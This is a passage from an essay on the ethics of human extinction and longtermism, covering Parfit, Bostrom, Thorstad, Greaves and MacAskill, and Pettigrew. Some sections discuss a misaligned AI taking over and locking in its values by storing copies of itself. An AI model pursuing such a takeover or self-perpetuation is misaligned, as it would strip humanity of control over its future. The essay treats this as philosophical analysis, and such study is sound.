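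In their other reply, which concerns the facts, they say they care about minds of every kind and want people to build superintelligence eventually, but doubt that an AI developed in haste would be a good successor. It might not be conscious and, even if it was, would be unlikely to want a universe of flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds lack the tolerance that makes people hope for a varied future. If they are right, the first of the four cases is very unlikely, and the future Sutton asks about is not imminent.

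This reply also explains why respect for other minds is no reason to hurry. If humanity waits, it can still create digital beings later, when it understands them better and can live alongside them. A takeover would remove that choice. The argument works even for someone who gives no special weight to humans, as long as waiting does not make a good outcome much less likely.

Doubts about consciousness are not enough to make the whole case, though. Anyone who uses Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² digital lives to show how much an AI takeover would destroy has accepted that machines can have valuable lives. They have to object instead that this AI would not create such lives, or would create bad ones. If someone denies that machines could ever be conscious, they can reject digital successors outright, but they must give up the largest estimates of what humanity could lose.

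Adams's view of humanity's future as a shared project gives a different reason to object. If people care about continuing what their ancestors began, happy machines with no interest in that history would not comfort them, though machines that people had raised on human culture and chosen as heirs might. On this view, how the successors came to power affects how much is lost, even if their lives would be equally good either way.

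### How long would the AI's values last?

Extinction stays permanent without anyone's effort, unless a new species or aliens take humanity's place. For a takeover to do as much damage, the AI's bad values would also have to last. If they lasted a million years and a good civilisation followed for the rest of a billion years, the loss would be only about 0.1 percent of V.

MacAskill's chapter on value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* gives reasons to expect such persistence. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future for an extremely long time. In the passages Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that AI systems could copy themselves exactly and move to new machines as old ones wore out, so they need never age or die. The ruling ideology could therefore in principle persist "as long as civilization does". Many of these passages are about people who use AI to lock in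 their own values, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that rules for itself.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same month, MacAskill said that AI systems in control might be benevolent and help people build a flourishing society, or might care about alien things with no moral value and leave humanity disempowered. He described the second outcome as potentially an indefinite loss of value.

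Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and old software decays even though people could keep it running. He thinks lock-in requires one power with stable values to take over everything, and he finds it unlikely that a single AI would get so far ahead of the others. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

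MacAskill's 2025 essay describes a mechanism that answers part of this objection. A dominant government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. As the AI systems in use learned and changed, the government's AI could reload the original copy to check whether they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the framers of the US Constitution to ask what they meant. Competition within the country would then no longer erode the values.

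A misaligned AI could use the same method by storing copies of itself. But if it wanted more capable successors, it would have to give a powerful new mind the right goals, which its makers had failed to do. It might succeed, since it would be better at research than they were, or it might decline to build anything smarter. Otherwise its values could drift. Drift could make a worthless future better or worse, so it gives no firm reason for comfort, but it does weaken the claim that a takeover is as final as extinction.

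### The people alive now

Parfit's reason for fearing extinction is often secondary in recent arguments about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that both the deaths of present people and the future matter. But they write that most people don't want a superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends, and they leave the discussion of successors to their book's supplement because the core argument doesn't need it. They see no conflict between the two concerns, because holding back from superintelligence for the foreseeable future would address both.

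In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) disputes that for people now alive. He considers only their interests, not those of future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching immediately raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, when

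(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to one third. The 97 percent is a break-even point for life expectancy and takes no account of how much more people might dread losing the years they already expect.

Waiting to make AI safer is usually better than never launching it, so Bostrom also calculated how long to wait. A short delay is enough if the risk falls very quickly. If the risk hardly falls at all, waiting brings little benefit, and people die in the meantime. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore better to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before full use. Discounting later years of life, or valuing each extra year less than the one before, generally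 makes longer waits worthwhile. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor makes the best wait shorter, because these people have less time left or less to lose.

Counting future generations can reverse the decision about when to launch. Suppose that launching now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and ten more years of research would cut this to 10 percent. In Bostrom's simple model, launching now gives each living person an expected 1,120 years. If they wait, about 22 percent of them die in the meantime and the average falls to about 990 years, so launching now is better for them. But waiting cuts the expected loss from 20 percent of V to 10 percent. For anyone who counts the whole future, as Parfit's utilitarians did, a ten-year delay is trivial compared with that reduction, assuming that nothing else goes wrong during the delay.

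Bostrom knows that his result depends on this choice. He left digital minds with moral status out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, along with aliens and simulations, as "arcane" considerations. In a preface to the forum version, he explained that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but dropped it for length and might never write it. When a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he would not endorse its person-affecting stance all things considered, and that he regarded it as one part of a more complex view.

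The paper still met strong opposition. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, reads it as mostly favouring rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes about his own chances of reaching 65 before AI kills him, so his objection starts partly from the same concern as Bostrom's model, the survival of people now alive. Much of such a dispute depends on how likely disaster is and how much a delay would help.

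The same is true of Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. If the risk is above 97 percent and research can't reduce it in time, never launching is also best for living people in Bostrom's simplest model. At a risk of 20 or 30 percent, a case for delaying beyond their lifetimes has to rest on something other than their own life expectancy, most obviously the value of the future.

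## Does a vast possible future make reducing extinction risk the top priority?

Parfit's passage claims only that extinction would be very bad. This is easy to confuse with two stronger claims, that lowering the probability of extinction has enormous expected value and that people should do this before anything else. How much good people do by lowering the risk also depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. Whether this work should come first depends on the resources it requires and on people's other duties.

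### If every century is as dangerous as this one

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued that the more dangerous the world is, the less there may be to gain from preventing extinction. His paper *High risk, low reward* opens with Parfit's two wars and uses a simple model that Ord devised. Every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

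v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With Ord's total risk of one in six, that comes to 5v. A future that could last ten million centuries is worth only as much as five centuries, because humanity will probably not survive to see the rest.

If people cut this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, they have a probability fr of preventing extinction this century. Preventing it saves this century, worth v, and the expected future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. A higher risk in every century raises the chance of preventing extinction now but lowers the expected value of the future saved, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's one-in-six risk raises the expected value of the future from 5v to 6v.

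Thorstad also considered a world that keeps improving, where the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on. The gain is then fv/r, so someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should value the same proportional cut 100 times less. Yet people who want to prevent extinction usually argue that it is likely.

But v is still large. Eight billion people living for a century have 800 billion years of life, so cutting this century's risk by 1 percent of its current level is worth 8 billion years of life. Cutting it by one trillionth of that level is worth less than one year. Thorstad's objection therefore removes the reason for valuing minuscule reductions in risk, but substantial reductions remain very valuable.

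The model also weakens Parfit's comparison but doesn't reverse it. If each victim of the 99 percent war loses 40 years of life, the total loss is about 0.4v. If the survivors would regain the prospects that peace would have brought, extinction would add a loss of 5v, about 12 times as much. With Bostrom's billion safe years, the ratio was about two million.

### If the danger is temporary

Ord expects the risk to fall if humanity gets through the present period. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. If the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century, humanity's future after this century is worth 9,999v. Together with the present century, that makes 10,000v. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting that value by one-sixth, which adds about 1,667v.

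The gain depends on how soon the danger ends and how far the risk falls. The table applies Thorstad's formula to removing all of this century's one-in-six risk.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 1 century | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17v | 9v | 1.5v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,667v | 804v | 53v |
| 1 in a million | 166,667v | 80,376v | 5,218v |

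A long period of danger lowers the gain from reducing extinction risk now, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety whatever people do. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

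A fall to one in 10,000 is a lot to expect. Ord puts the natural risk alone at about that level, so human-made risk would have to disappear almost completely, including the risk from technologies nobody has yet invented. It would also have to stay that low for thousands of centuries.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how. If nations acted as one, a country with 5 percent of the world's population would have reason to give extinction 20 times as much weight as it does now, but he thinks this is far less than the hypothesis requires.

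An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise reason. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more and more on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas Ord's largest risks come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. Another problem is that each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety.

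Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, which make up very little of the total risk Ord estimates. It would protect much less against an engineered disease or a hostile AI, either of which could probably reach Mars. Settling other star systems might give real protection because they are so far apart, but only after many millennia.

Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. This is a serious gap, because his critics rely on it. The arrangements that MacAskill thinks could lock in a set of values could also lock in safety. But a commenter on one reply to Thorstad pointed out that this changes the argument. People would be reducing the risk from dangerous technology in the hope that an even more powerful technology would remove all other risks.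 Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept this version of the argument.

### What the large totals leave out

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examined particular calculations, starting with Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That is correct only if the reduction, a probability of 10⁻⁸, is an added chance of surviving the whole billion years. If the risk is constant, it must be about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad printed 1.6) for humanity to have even that chance. Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times higher.

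No generation alone can bring the average extinction risk down to one in a million per century. If this century carries a one-in-ten risk, the next 100,000 centuries would have to carry almost none to reach that average. Later generations would have to keep making sacrifices mainly for people born long after them, and nobody alive today could make them do so.

Thorstad next objects that people estimate the value of preventing one danger as if there were no others. His example is a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1 percent, which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had proposed as a test case. If the chance of biological extinction is 2 percent per century, their method gives a cost of about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century,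 it rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

Thorstad also objects to assuming that humanity will be as numerous as its resources allow. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's more modest estimate was eighty trillion. If the projection is right, raising the birth rate could matter as much as preventing extinction. But the projection holds only if a trend that is just decades old continues for many centuries, and Thorstad accepts that it may prove wrong.

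### Is a 1 percent chance of safety enough?

In December 2025 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that none of this reduces the value of the future enough to undermine the case for reducing extinction risk. If there is only a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever bring the risk close to zero, and only a 10 percent chance that it would survive until then, preventing an extinction is worth one hundredth as much. Dividing Bostrom's 10⁵² lives by 100 still leaves 10⁵⁰ lives.

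The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's model. Let c be the probability that the risk falls to one in 10,000 after this century, and suppose that otherwise it stays at one in six. Removing this century's risk then adds 1,667cv + (1 − c)v. The gain is about 168v if c is 10 percent and about 18v if c is 1 percent. If c is one in 10,000, the gain is about 1.2v, and the possibility that the risk will fall adds almost nothing to it.

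Later that month, Thorstad answered in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), that his critics were assigning such probabilities without evidence. Anyone can describe a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, but nobody should give that future a 1 percent chance. The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability of even one in 100,000. He also warned that defenders of longtermism appeal to small probabilities many times over, each time reducing the value they started with.

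Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised in the post, replied in the comments that people start with different views about what is plausible. He thought Thorstad could not treat his own starting point as the default and require everyone else to argue against it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Beckstead's similar view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will survive a billion years, or that it won't.

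Thorstad is right that a claim needs evidence before it deserves a probability of 1 percent. But there is much more evidence for a fall in risk than for the story about Carol. Until recently humanity faced little more than natural risk, so the present danger is the exception. The weakest part of the hypothesis is that risk will stay low for so long among people who have powerful technology, because there is no historical example of that.

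### Strong longtermism and tiny probabilities

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill make the most careful argument for putting the far future first. They define strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses. The claim is that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century or so. They updated the paper for the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*, but *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, a forum post about the book, counts their essay among those that aren't novel.

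Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the future with spending on malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 250,000 lives for a billion dollars. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If humanity would otherwise stay on Earth for 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each, that chance would save a billion lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the nets would.

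Under a constant risk of one in six per century, the same chance of preventing the catastrophe would save an expected six centuries instead of 10,000, or 600,000 lives. That is still more than the nets would save, but only 2.4 times as many, so the case for strong longtermism would be much weaker.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument relies on small chances of enormous benefits. They consider a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. They call this problem "fanaticism" and consider it one of the most plausible ways their case might fail.

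Their first answer is that the alternatives may be worse. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a series of trades. Someone starts out certain to save 1,000 lives, and each trade multiplies the number saved by ten but lowers the chance of success by 1 percent of its current value. Each trade looks good, but after about 2,750 of them, the person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. To avoid ending up there, they must either refuse a much larger benefit at some point because of a tiny drop in its probability, or deny that the last gamble is better than the first whenever each gamble is better than the one before it.

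Their other answer is that a whole society's chances of preventing extinction aren't so small. Wearing a helmet is sensible on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a billion dollars might lower the risk from AI by ten times that much. They concede that the case is harder to make for individuals, because at the same rate a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by only one in ten billion.

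However, the cycling figure comes from accident records, while the AI figure is a judgement about something that has never happened. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes a similar difference in *an epistemic defense of rounding down*, which discusses a mugger who promises a billion dollars tomorrow in return for a wallet today. Nobody has a model showing that one such mugger in a billion tells the truth. The number is based only on a sense that some imaginable story would make the promise true.

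Thorstad adds that if averting a catastrophe brings the great benefit only when the risk later falls, the relevant probability is smaller than the chance of averting the catastrophe. If that chance is one in 100,000 and the chance of lasting safety afterwards is one in 1,000, the chance of securing the vast future is one in 100 million. A person who ignores chances below one in a million, as the mathematician Émile Borel recommended, would disregard it.

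### How much would people have to give up?

In his review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, Jim Holt asks what people should pay to lower the risk in every future century at once. With a constant risk of one in six, he values humanity's future at six centuries, one more than Thorstad does, because Holt counts the century in which humanity dies out. Halving the risk permanently adds six centuries, halving it again adds 12, and a third halving adds 24. Eliminating all human-made risk would extend the expected future to 10,000 centuries. Holt concludes that "the more we sacrifice, the more we become obliged to sacrifice", with no stopping point short of bankruptcy.

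That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Each halving of the risk doubles the benefit, so if the cost more than doubles each time, people will at some point have reason to stop. Holt also assumes that the present generation can control the risk in every later century. If people can affect only this century's risk, and later risk stays high, they can never gain more than the value of the present century. Thorstad counts this in favour of utilitarianism, which seems less demanding if the future will probably be short. But if the danger is temporary, the possible gain is again over a thousand times the value of the present century, and Holt's objection keeps most of its force.

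Greaves and MacAskill argue that even people who reject utilitarianism should accept that morality can demand large sacrifices when the stakes are this high. Most people think someone can be morally required to give up luxuries or live apart from their family during a war. They argue that people ought to choose one of the best options if a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and the choice violates no serious moral constraint. There may be a limit to the sacrifice that morality can require, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any rich society is near it. Ord's observation that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction supports their doubt.

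Some philosophers would reply that tiny benefits to each of many people never add up to a reason for letting one person die. Greaves and MacAskill answer that citizens can have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, even though each citizen's contribution makes almost no difference to anyone else. They concede in a footnote that those examples don't involve leaving identified people to die, whereas spending on the far future instead of malaria nets might.

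These arguments support spending much more on the future than people do now, but they don't show that the far future should remain the priority no matter how much people have already spent on it. Greaves and Tarsney make a similar distinction in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

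### What should a risk-averse altruist do?

All these calculations treat a gamble as worth its average result. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, starts from Parfit's three outcomes and drops that assumption. He argues that someone who dislikes risk but accepts the rest of the longtermist reasoning should prefer to bring about extinction.

Pettigrew considers four futures. One is long and happy, with ten billion people living extremely well for a billion years, and he values it at 10¹⁹. Another is equally long but miserable, and he values it at −10¹⁹. The other two are imminent extinction and a broad middle case, which is by far the most likely. He gives the happy future a one-in-a-million chance and the miserable one a one-in-a-billion chance. A donor can do nothing, support a "Happy Future Fund", or support a "Quiet End Foundation" that works for humanity's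 painless extinction. The fund raises the chance of the happy future by three in ten billion, but because it helps humanity survive, it also raises the chance of the miserable one by one in ten billion.

On average, the fund does good. Pettigrew instead uses philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets people give bad results more weight than their probability alone would justify. The theory ranks outcomes from worst to best, then transforms the chance of doing at least as well as each one. In Pettigrew's example, a moderately risk-averse person raises that chance to a power of about 1.5. Such a person would value an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species or none as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

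That power shrinks the one-in-a-million chance of the happy future to one in a billion, but slightly increases the weight of the miserable future. The fund's added chance of misery then counts about 330 times as much as its added chance of happiness. The donor should therefore prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to supporting the fund.

Pettigrew also suggests that this may hold for donors who like risk. He considers eight roped climbers who must either go on, risking a fall that would injure them all, or turn back. All eight want the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three are too risk-averse to continue. Pettigrew thinks their leader should turn back, because people who take risks for others should give extra weight to the most cautious. Since most people are risk-averse, he infers that anyone choosing on behalf of humanity should probably be cautious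 too.

One could resist the argument by rejecting Buchak's theory, because it can lead someone to make two cautious choices that together guarantee 98 new birds when two risky choices would have guaranteed 100. Pettigrew replies that a person who knew about both choices in advance would take the risky pair.

Another way is to count goods other than happiness. If Sidgwick's "ideal goods" make the happy future better, and their absence doesn't make the miserable one worse, even a cautious donor might support the fund. For that to happen with Pettigrew's numbers, the happy future would have to be over 330 times as good as the miserable one is bad. Pettigrew finds such adjustments rather ad hoc. He also rejects an appeal to obligations to past generations, because they presumably wanted humanity to continue only if life was worth living.

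People could also object that nobody has the right to end humanity. Greaves and MacAskill's argument from high stakes applies only where no serious moral constraint forbids the action, so someone can accept the argument and still refuse to support the Quiet End Foundation. The objection would be weaker if everyone had freely agreed to have no more children.

The most practical reply is that Pettigrew gives the donor too few options. Someone who fears a long miserable future could, for example, try to prevent permanent tyranny without making extinction more likely. If that work reduced the chance of misery as much as the Quiet End Foundation would, the cautious donor should prefer it, because it would keep the chance of a happy future.

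## Which of these uses did Parfit's own writings support?

After *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed human extinction at the end of two more books, in talks to effective altruists, and in an article he submitted the day before he died in 2017. He stated outright several things that he had only suggested in the 1984 passage. He also developed a theory of population that conflicts with some of the arguments others built on that passage.

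### The survival of humanity

In the second volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". In his view, science and technology had changed the world faster than ever before, and people would soon have even greater powers to transform themselves and their successors. He thought that if people act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, also quotes Parfit's conclusion: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

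Six years later, in the third volume, Parfit (2017) wrote that what matters most is "how we respond to various risks to the survival of humanity". He added that people are creating some of those risks, and that later generations could end them by settling other parts of the galaxy. The 1984 passage doesn't mention risk or settling space.

Parfit's unfinished article, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), adds that people ought to reduce the risk of extinction. He wrote that it would be wrong "to increase or ignore existential risks to the future of humanity". McMahan edited the article for publication but changed very little, so this claim is Parfit's own. "Existential risk" was Bostrom's term, but the draft had no notes to show where Parfit found it.

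Parfit gave few reasons for thinking the present so important. MacAskill observes that Parfit simply asserts it in his books. Parfit offered one argument in a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015, which MacAskill also quotes. He said that human history might end soon in many ways, the simplest being a very large asteroid, and that humanity will be safer once it has spread beyond the Earth. He added that nuclear war, his only example in 1984, is probably not one of those ways.

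The threat of asteroids explains why settling space would make people safer, but not why this period is more dangerous than earlier ones, since the threat was just as great in every earlier century. To explain the greater danger now, Parfit had to appeal to the risks people create. Spreading out through space protects people less against those risks, as Thorstad argued. Parfit's hopes for a very long future therefore depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he did little to defend.

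Parfit's argument also depended on the future being good. In 2011 he was inclined to believe that past happiness had outweighed past suffering, and in the 2017 article he wrote that later generations would be able to prevent most human suffering. Those generations might not use that ability if they were indifferent to suffering.

### Why extinction would be bad if it harmed nobody

The 2017 article begins with a case in which humanity loses its future but nobody is worse off. Everyone discovers a way to live for a thousand years, but it would leave them unable to have children. They all choose the long life, and human history ends when they die. Parfit thought this outcome would probably be "very much worse" than survival, and the choice wrong, because of what later people could achieve in the next million or billion years.

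In 1984 Parfit had no settled explanation of how that could be true. He now relied on McMahan's idea that people who come into existence with lives worth living receive an "existential benefit". Their lives are good for them, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. One outcome can then be worse than another because it is less good for people, without being worse for anyone. Parfit thought that existential benefits improve an outcome as much as ordinary benefits do.

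Parfit's main argument concerns a man called Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Most people agree that this life would be bad for Sam, even though nobody would be better off if he never existed. Parfit argued that if a terrible life can be bad for someone in this way, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way. This is a strong reply to people who say that only the miserable life counts because nobody misses out on a happy one. It is weaker against Frick, whose asymmetry concerns people's duties and doesn't require harms and benefits to differ in kind.

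### Does the number of future lives multiply their value?

If existing is a benefit, a larger happy population receives more benefit, which could lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit responded by judging benefits in two ways. An outcome is in one way better if people together receive more, and in another way better if each person receives more. Two hundred people at a well-being level of 100 are better than one hundred at the same level, because the total is higher. One hundred people at level 100 are better than two hundred at level 50, because the total is the same and each person has more.

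Sometimes the two measures conflict. One million people at level 1,000 have a total of one billion, while 100 billion people at level 1 have a total of 100 billion. Parfit judged the smaller population better, because a thousandfold difference in each life matters more than a hundredfold difference in the total. But he had no formula for such cases, and he found it harder to choose between a population at level 100 and one twice as large at level 75.

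Parfit admitted that this principle might still form part of an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. He gave the rest of his answer in a lecture, *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016), on a subject he had also discussed at an effective altruism conference at All Souls in 2014. In the lecture, he accepted that every life worth living makes the world better, and that the combined value of such lives has no upper limit. But he also held that enough people with very good lives are better than any number of people whose lives are much less good.

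These claims contradict each other if value is a number, because a total without a limit must eventually pass any fixed amount. Parfit replied that when things differ greatly in kind, their values have no exact positions on a scale. "Not worse than" then doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next. Suppose that being a fairly successful writer is no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor is no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. It doesn't follow that the less successful writer's life is no worse than the more successful one's.

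Parfit used this to block the usual argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which relies on a long series of worlds. Each world has many more people than the one before, but their lives are slightly less good. Parfit denied that each world is better than the one before. He held that neighbouring worlds are at most "imprecisely equally good", so one cannot conclude from the series that the last world, where lives are barely worth living, is better than the first.

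In one version of the argument, 1,000 people are at level 101 and a billion others are at level 95. If everyone were at level 99 instead, the 1,000 would each lose 2 and the billion would each gain 4. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit had to deny that this change makes the world better. He conceded that the denial is not plausible in itself, but found the Repugnant Conclusion even harder to believe. Huemer accepted the Repugnant Conclusion instead. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit's view still has objectionable implications.

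On Parfit's view, the value of a very large future depends heavily on how good its lives are. If Bostrom's 10⁵² digital lives were as good as the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth, the view implies that the larger future would be better, and it sets no limit on how good a future can be. But it doesn't imply that the larger future would be 10³⁶ times as good, because Parfit didn't say how many extra lives would make up for a given loss of quality. If the digital minds had only faint pleasures, no number of them would make their future better than the smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit found it repugnant to prefer vast numbers of cows munching grass, or lizards basking in the sun, to many people living the best human lives.

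Bostrom's simple multiplication is therefore in tension with Parfit's late view, except when it compares lives of similar quality. MacAskill's willingness to accept the Repugnant Conclusion is also in tension with that view. So is his critical level, because it implies that a large enough population of people with fairly good lives could be worse than a smaller population full of suffering. Parfit wrote that he could not see how a view of that kind could be true.

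### Catastrophes that people survive

In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek try to combine Parfit's principles. They argue that he had found everything he needed for Theory X, the account of beneficence he was looking for in 1984. They draw on unpublished drafts as well as his last papers, but he never endorsed the combination himself. They use "P-catastrophe" to mean the loss of what he called the best things in life, such as art, science, deep love and friendship.

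Beard and Kaczmarek's version of the nuclear example reverses Parfit's original ranking. In it, a war kills 99 percent of people, and the survivors' descendants live for millions of years in a ruined world where lives are barely worth living. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would still count the descendants' extinction as an enormous loss. But on Beard and Kaczmarek's reading of Parfit, the war is the greater loss, because no amount of such life could make up for the loss of the best things.

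This supports counting permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe better than anything in the 1984 passage does, though it comes from a reconstruction of Parfit's view. It supports Ord's definition more than Bostrom's. On Parfit's late view, the contented, stagnant world that Bostrom counted as a catastrophe keeps much of what matters most, if people there still write great novels and raise their children well. It would be a comparable loss only if the best things also disappeared, as in the world Parfit once imagined where the only good things are muzak and potatoes.

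His view also limits what people should sacrifice to make history longer. In one version of the cave example from *Reasons and Persons*, people on the surface accept slightly worse lives to stock the caves for those who come later. Each sacrifice seems worthwhile because it helps far more people than it harms. After enough sacrifices, everyone for millions of years has a life barely worth living. Beard and Kaczmarek think this outcome would be unacceptable on Parfit's late view, and that even the early sacrifices probably wouldn't count as clear improvements. This partly answers Holt's fear that people would have to give up more and more for the future. But the limit doesn't apply if the sacrifices would preserve a future as good as the present, which is the kind of future Parfit expected.

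### Successors, digital minds and AI

Parfit did not think the future had to belong to *Homo sapiens*. He wrote of "descendants or successors", and thought that "future humans, or supra-humans" might achieve great goods that people cannot yet imagine. Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" and Ord's broad use of "humanity" therefore agree with him. Parfit's phrases leave open whether a successor could be a computer program. Including programs requires the further premise that machines can have experiences, and his treatment of simple animals suggests that those experiences would have to be rich for the machines to count for much.

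Parfit doesn't mention AI in either the 2017 article or his late talk at EAGxOxford, a conference for effective altruists. Extending his argument to a misaligned AI system requires two more claims, that such a system could take control and that the future it built would be much worse than a human one. Both are compatible with his writings, and the second also fits his emphasis on quality, since a galaxy full of machines that produce nothing anyone experiences would contain none of the best things in life.

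Suppose instead that an AI killed everyone and its successors flourished. Under Parfit's late principles, the value of this outcome would depend partly on how good the successors' lives were, and the outcome might be good. But he separated the goodness of an outcome from the rightness of the act that causes it. In an unpublished draft that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, he considered the ancient Greeks, whose art and philosophy depended partly on slavery. He suggested that they ought to have abolished slavery even if this had prevented most of their achievements and history would then have gone no better overall.

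By the same reasoning, someone could admire the AI's civilisation and still think it wrong to build a system that would kill everyone. Parfit's last published lines on the subject suggest a similar view. He hoped that some successors would create worlds that give everyone reason to be glad the universe exists, "though failing to justify past suffering".

### Very small chances

In section 27 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit defended multiplying small chances by large benefits, though he never applied that calculation to a small reduction in risk and the value of the long future. He argued against ignoring chances merely because they are small. His main example was voting in an American presidential election. One vote in a large marginal state might have a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result, but the result affected 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of the vote was therefore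 twice the average benefit per American of having the better president. If that average was worth $50 and voting took $20 worth of time, the vote was worth $100 and easily justified.

Parfit's other example is closer to the case of extinction. He argued that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any day. Over ten days, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. Parfit concluded that when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored".

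Taken literally, that sentence supports even Bostrom's calculation with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but Parfit's examples support much less. He wrote that the large number of people "roughly" cancels the smallness of the chance. In his cases, multiplying the number by the chance gives about one or two, compared with 10³⁰ lives in Bostrom's calculation. The voting estimate also came from knowledge of elections, and Parfit said several writers agreed on it. Nobody has comparable grounds for a figure of 10⁻²⁰.

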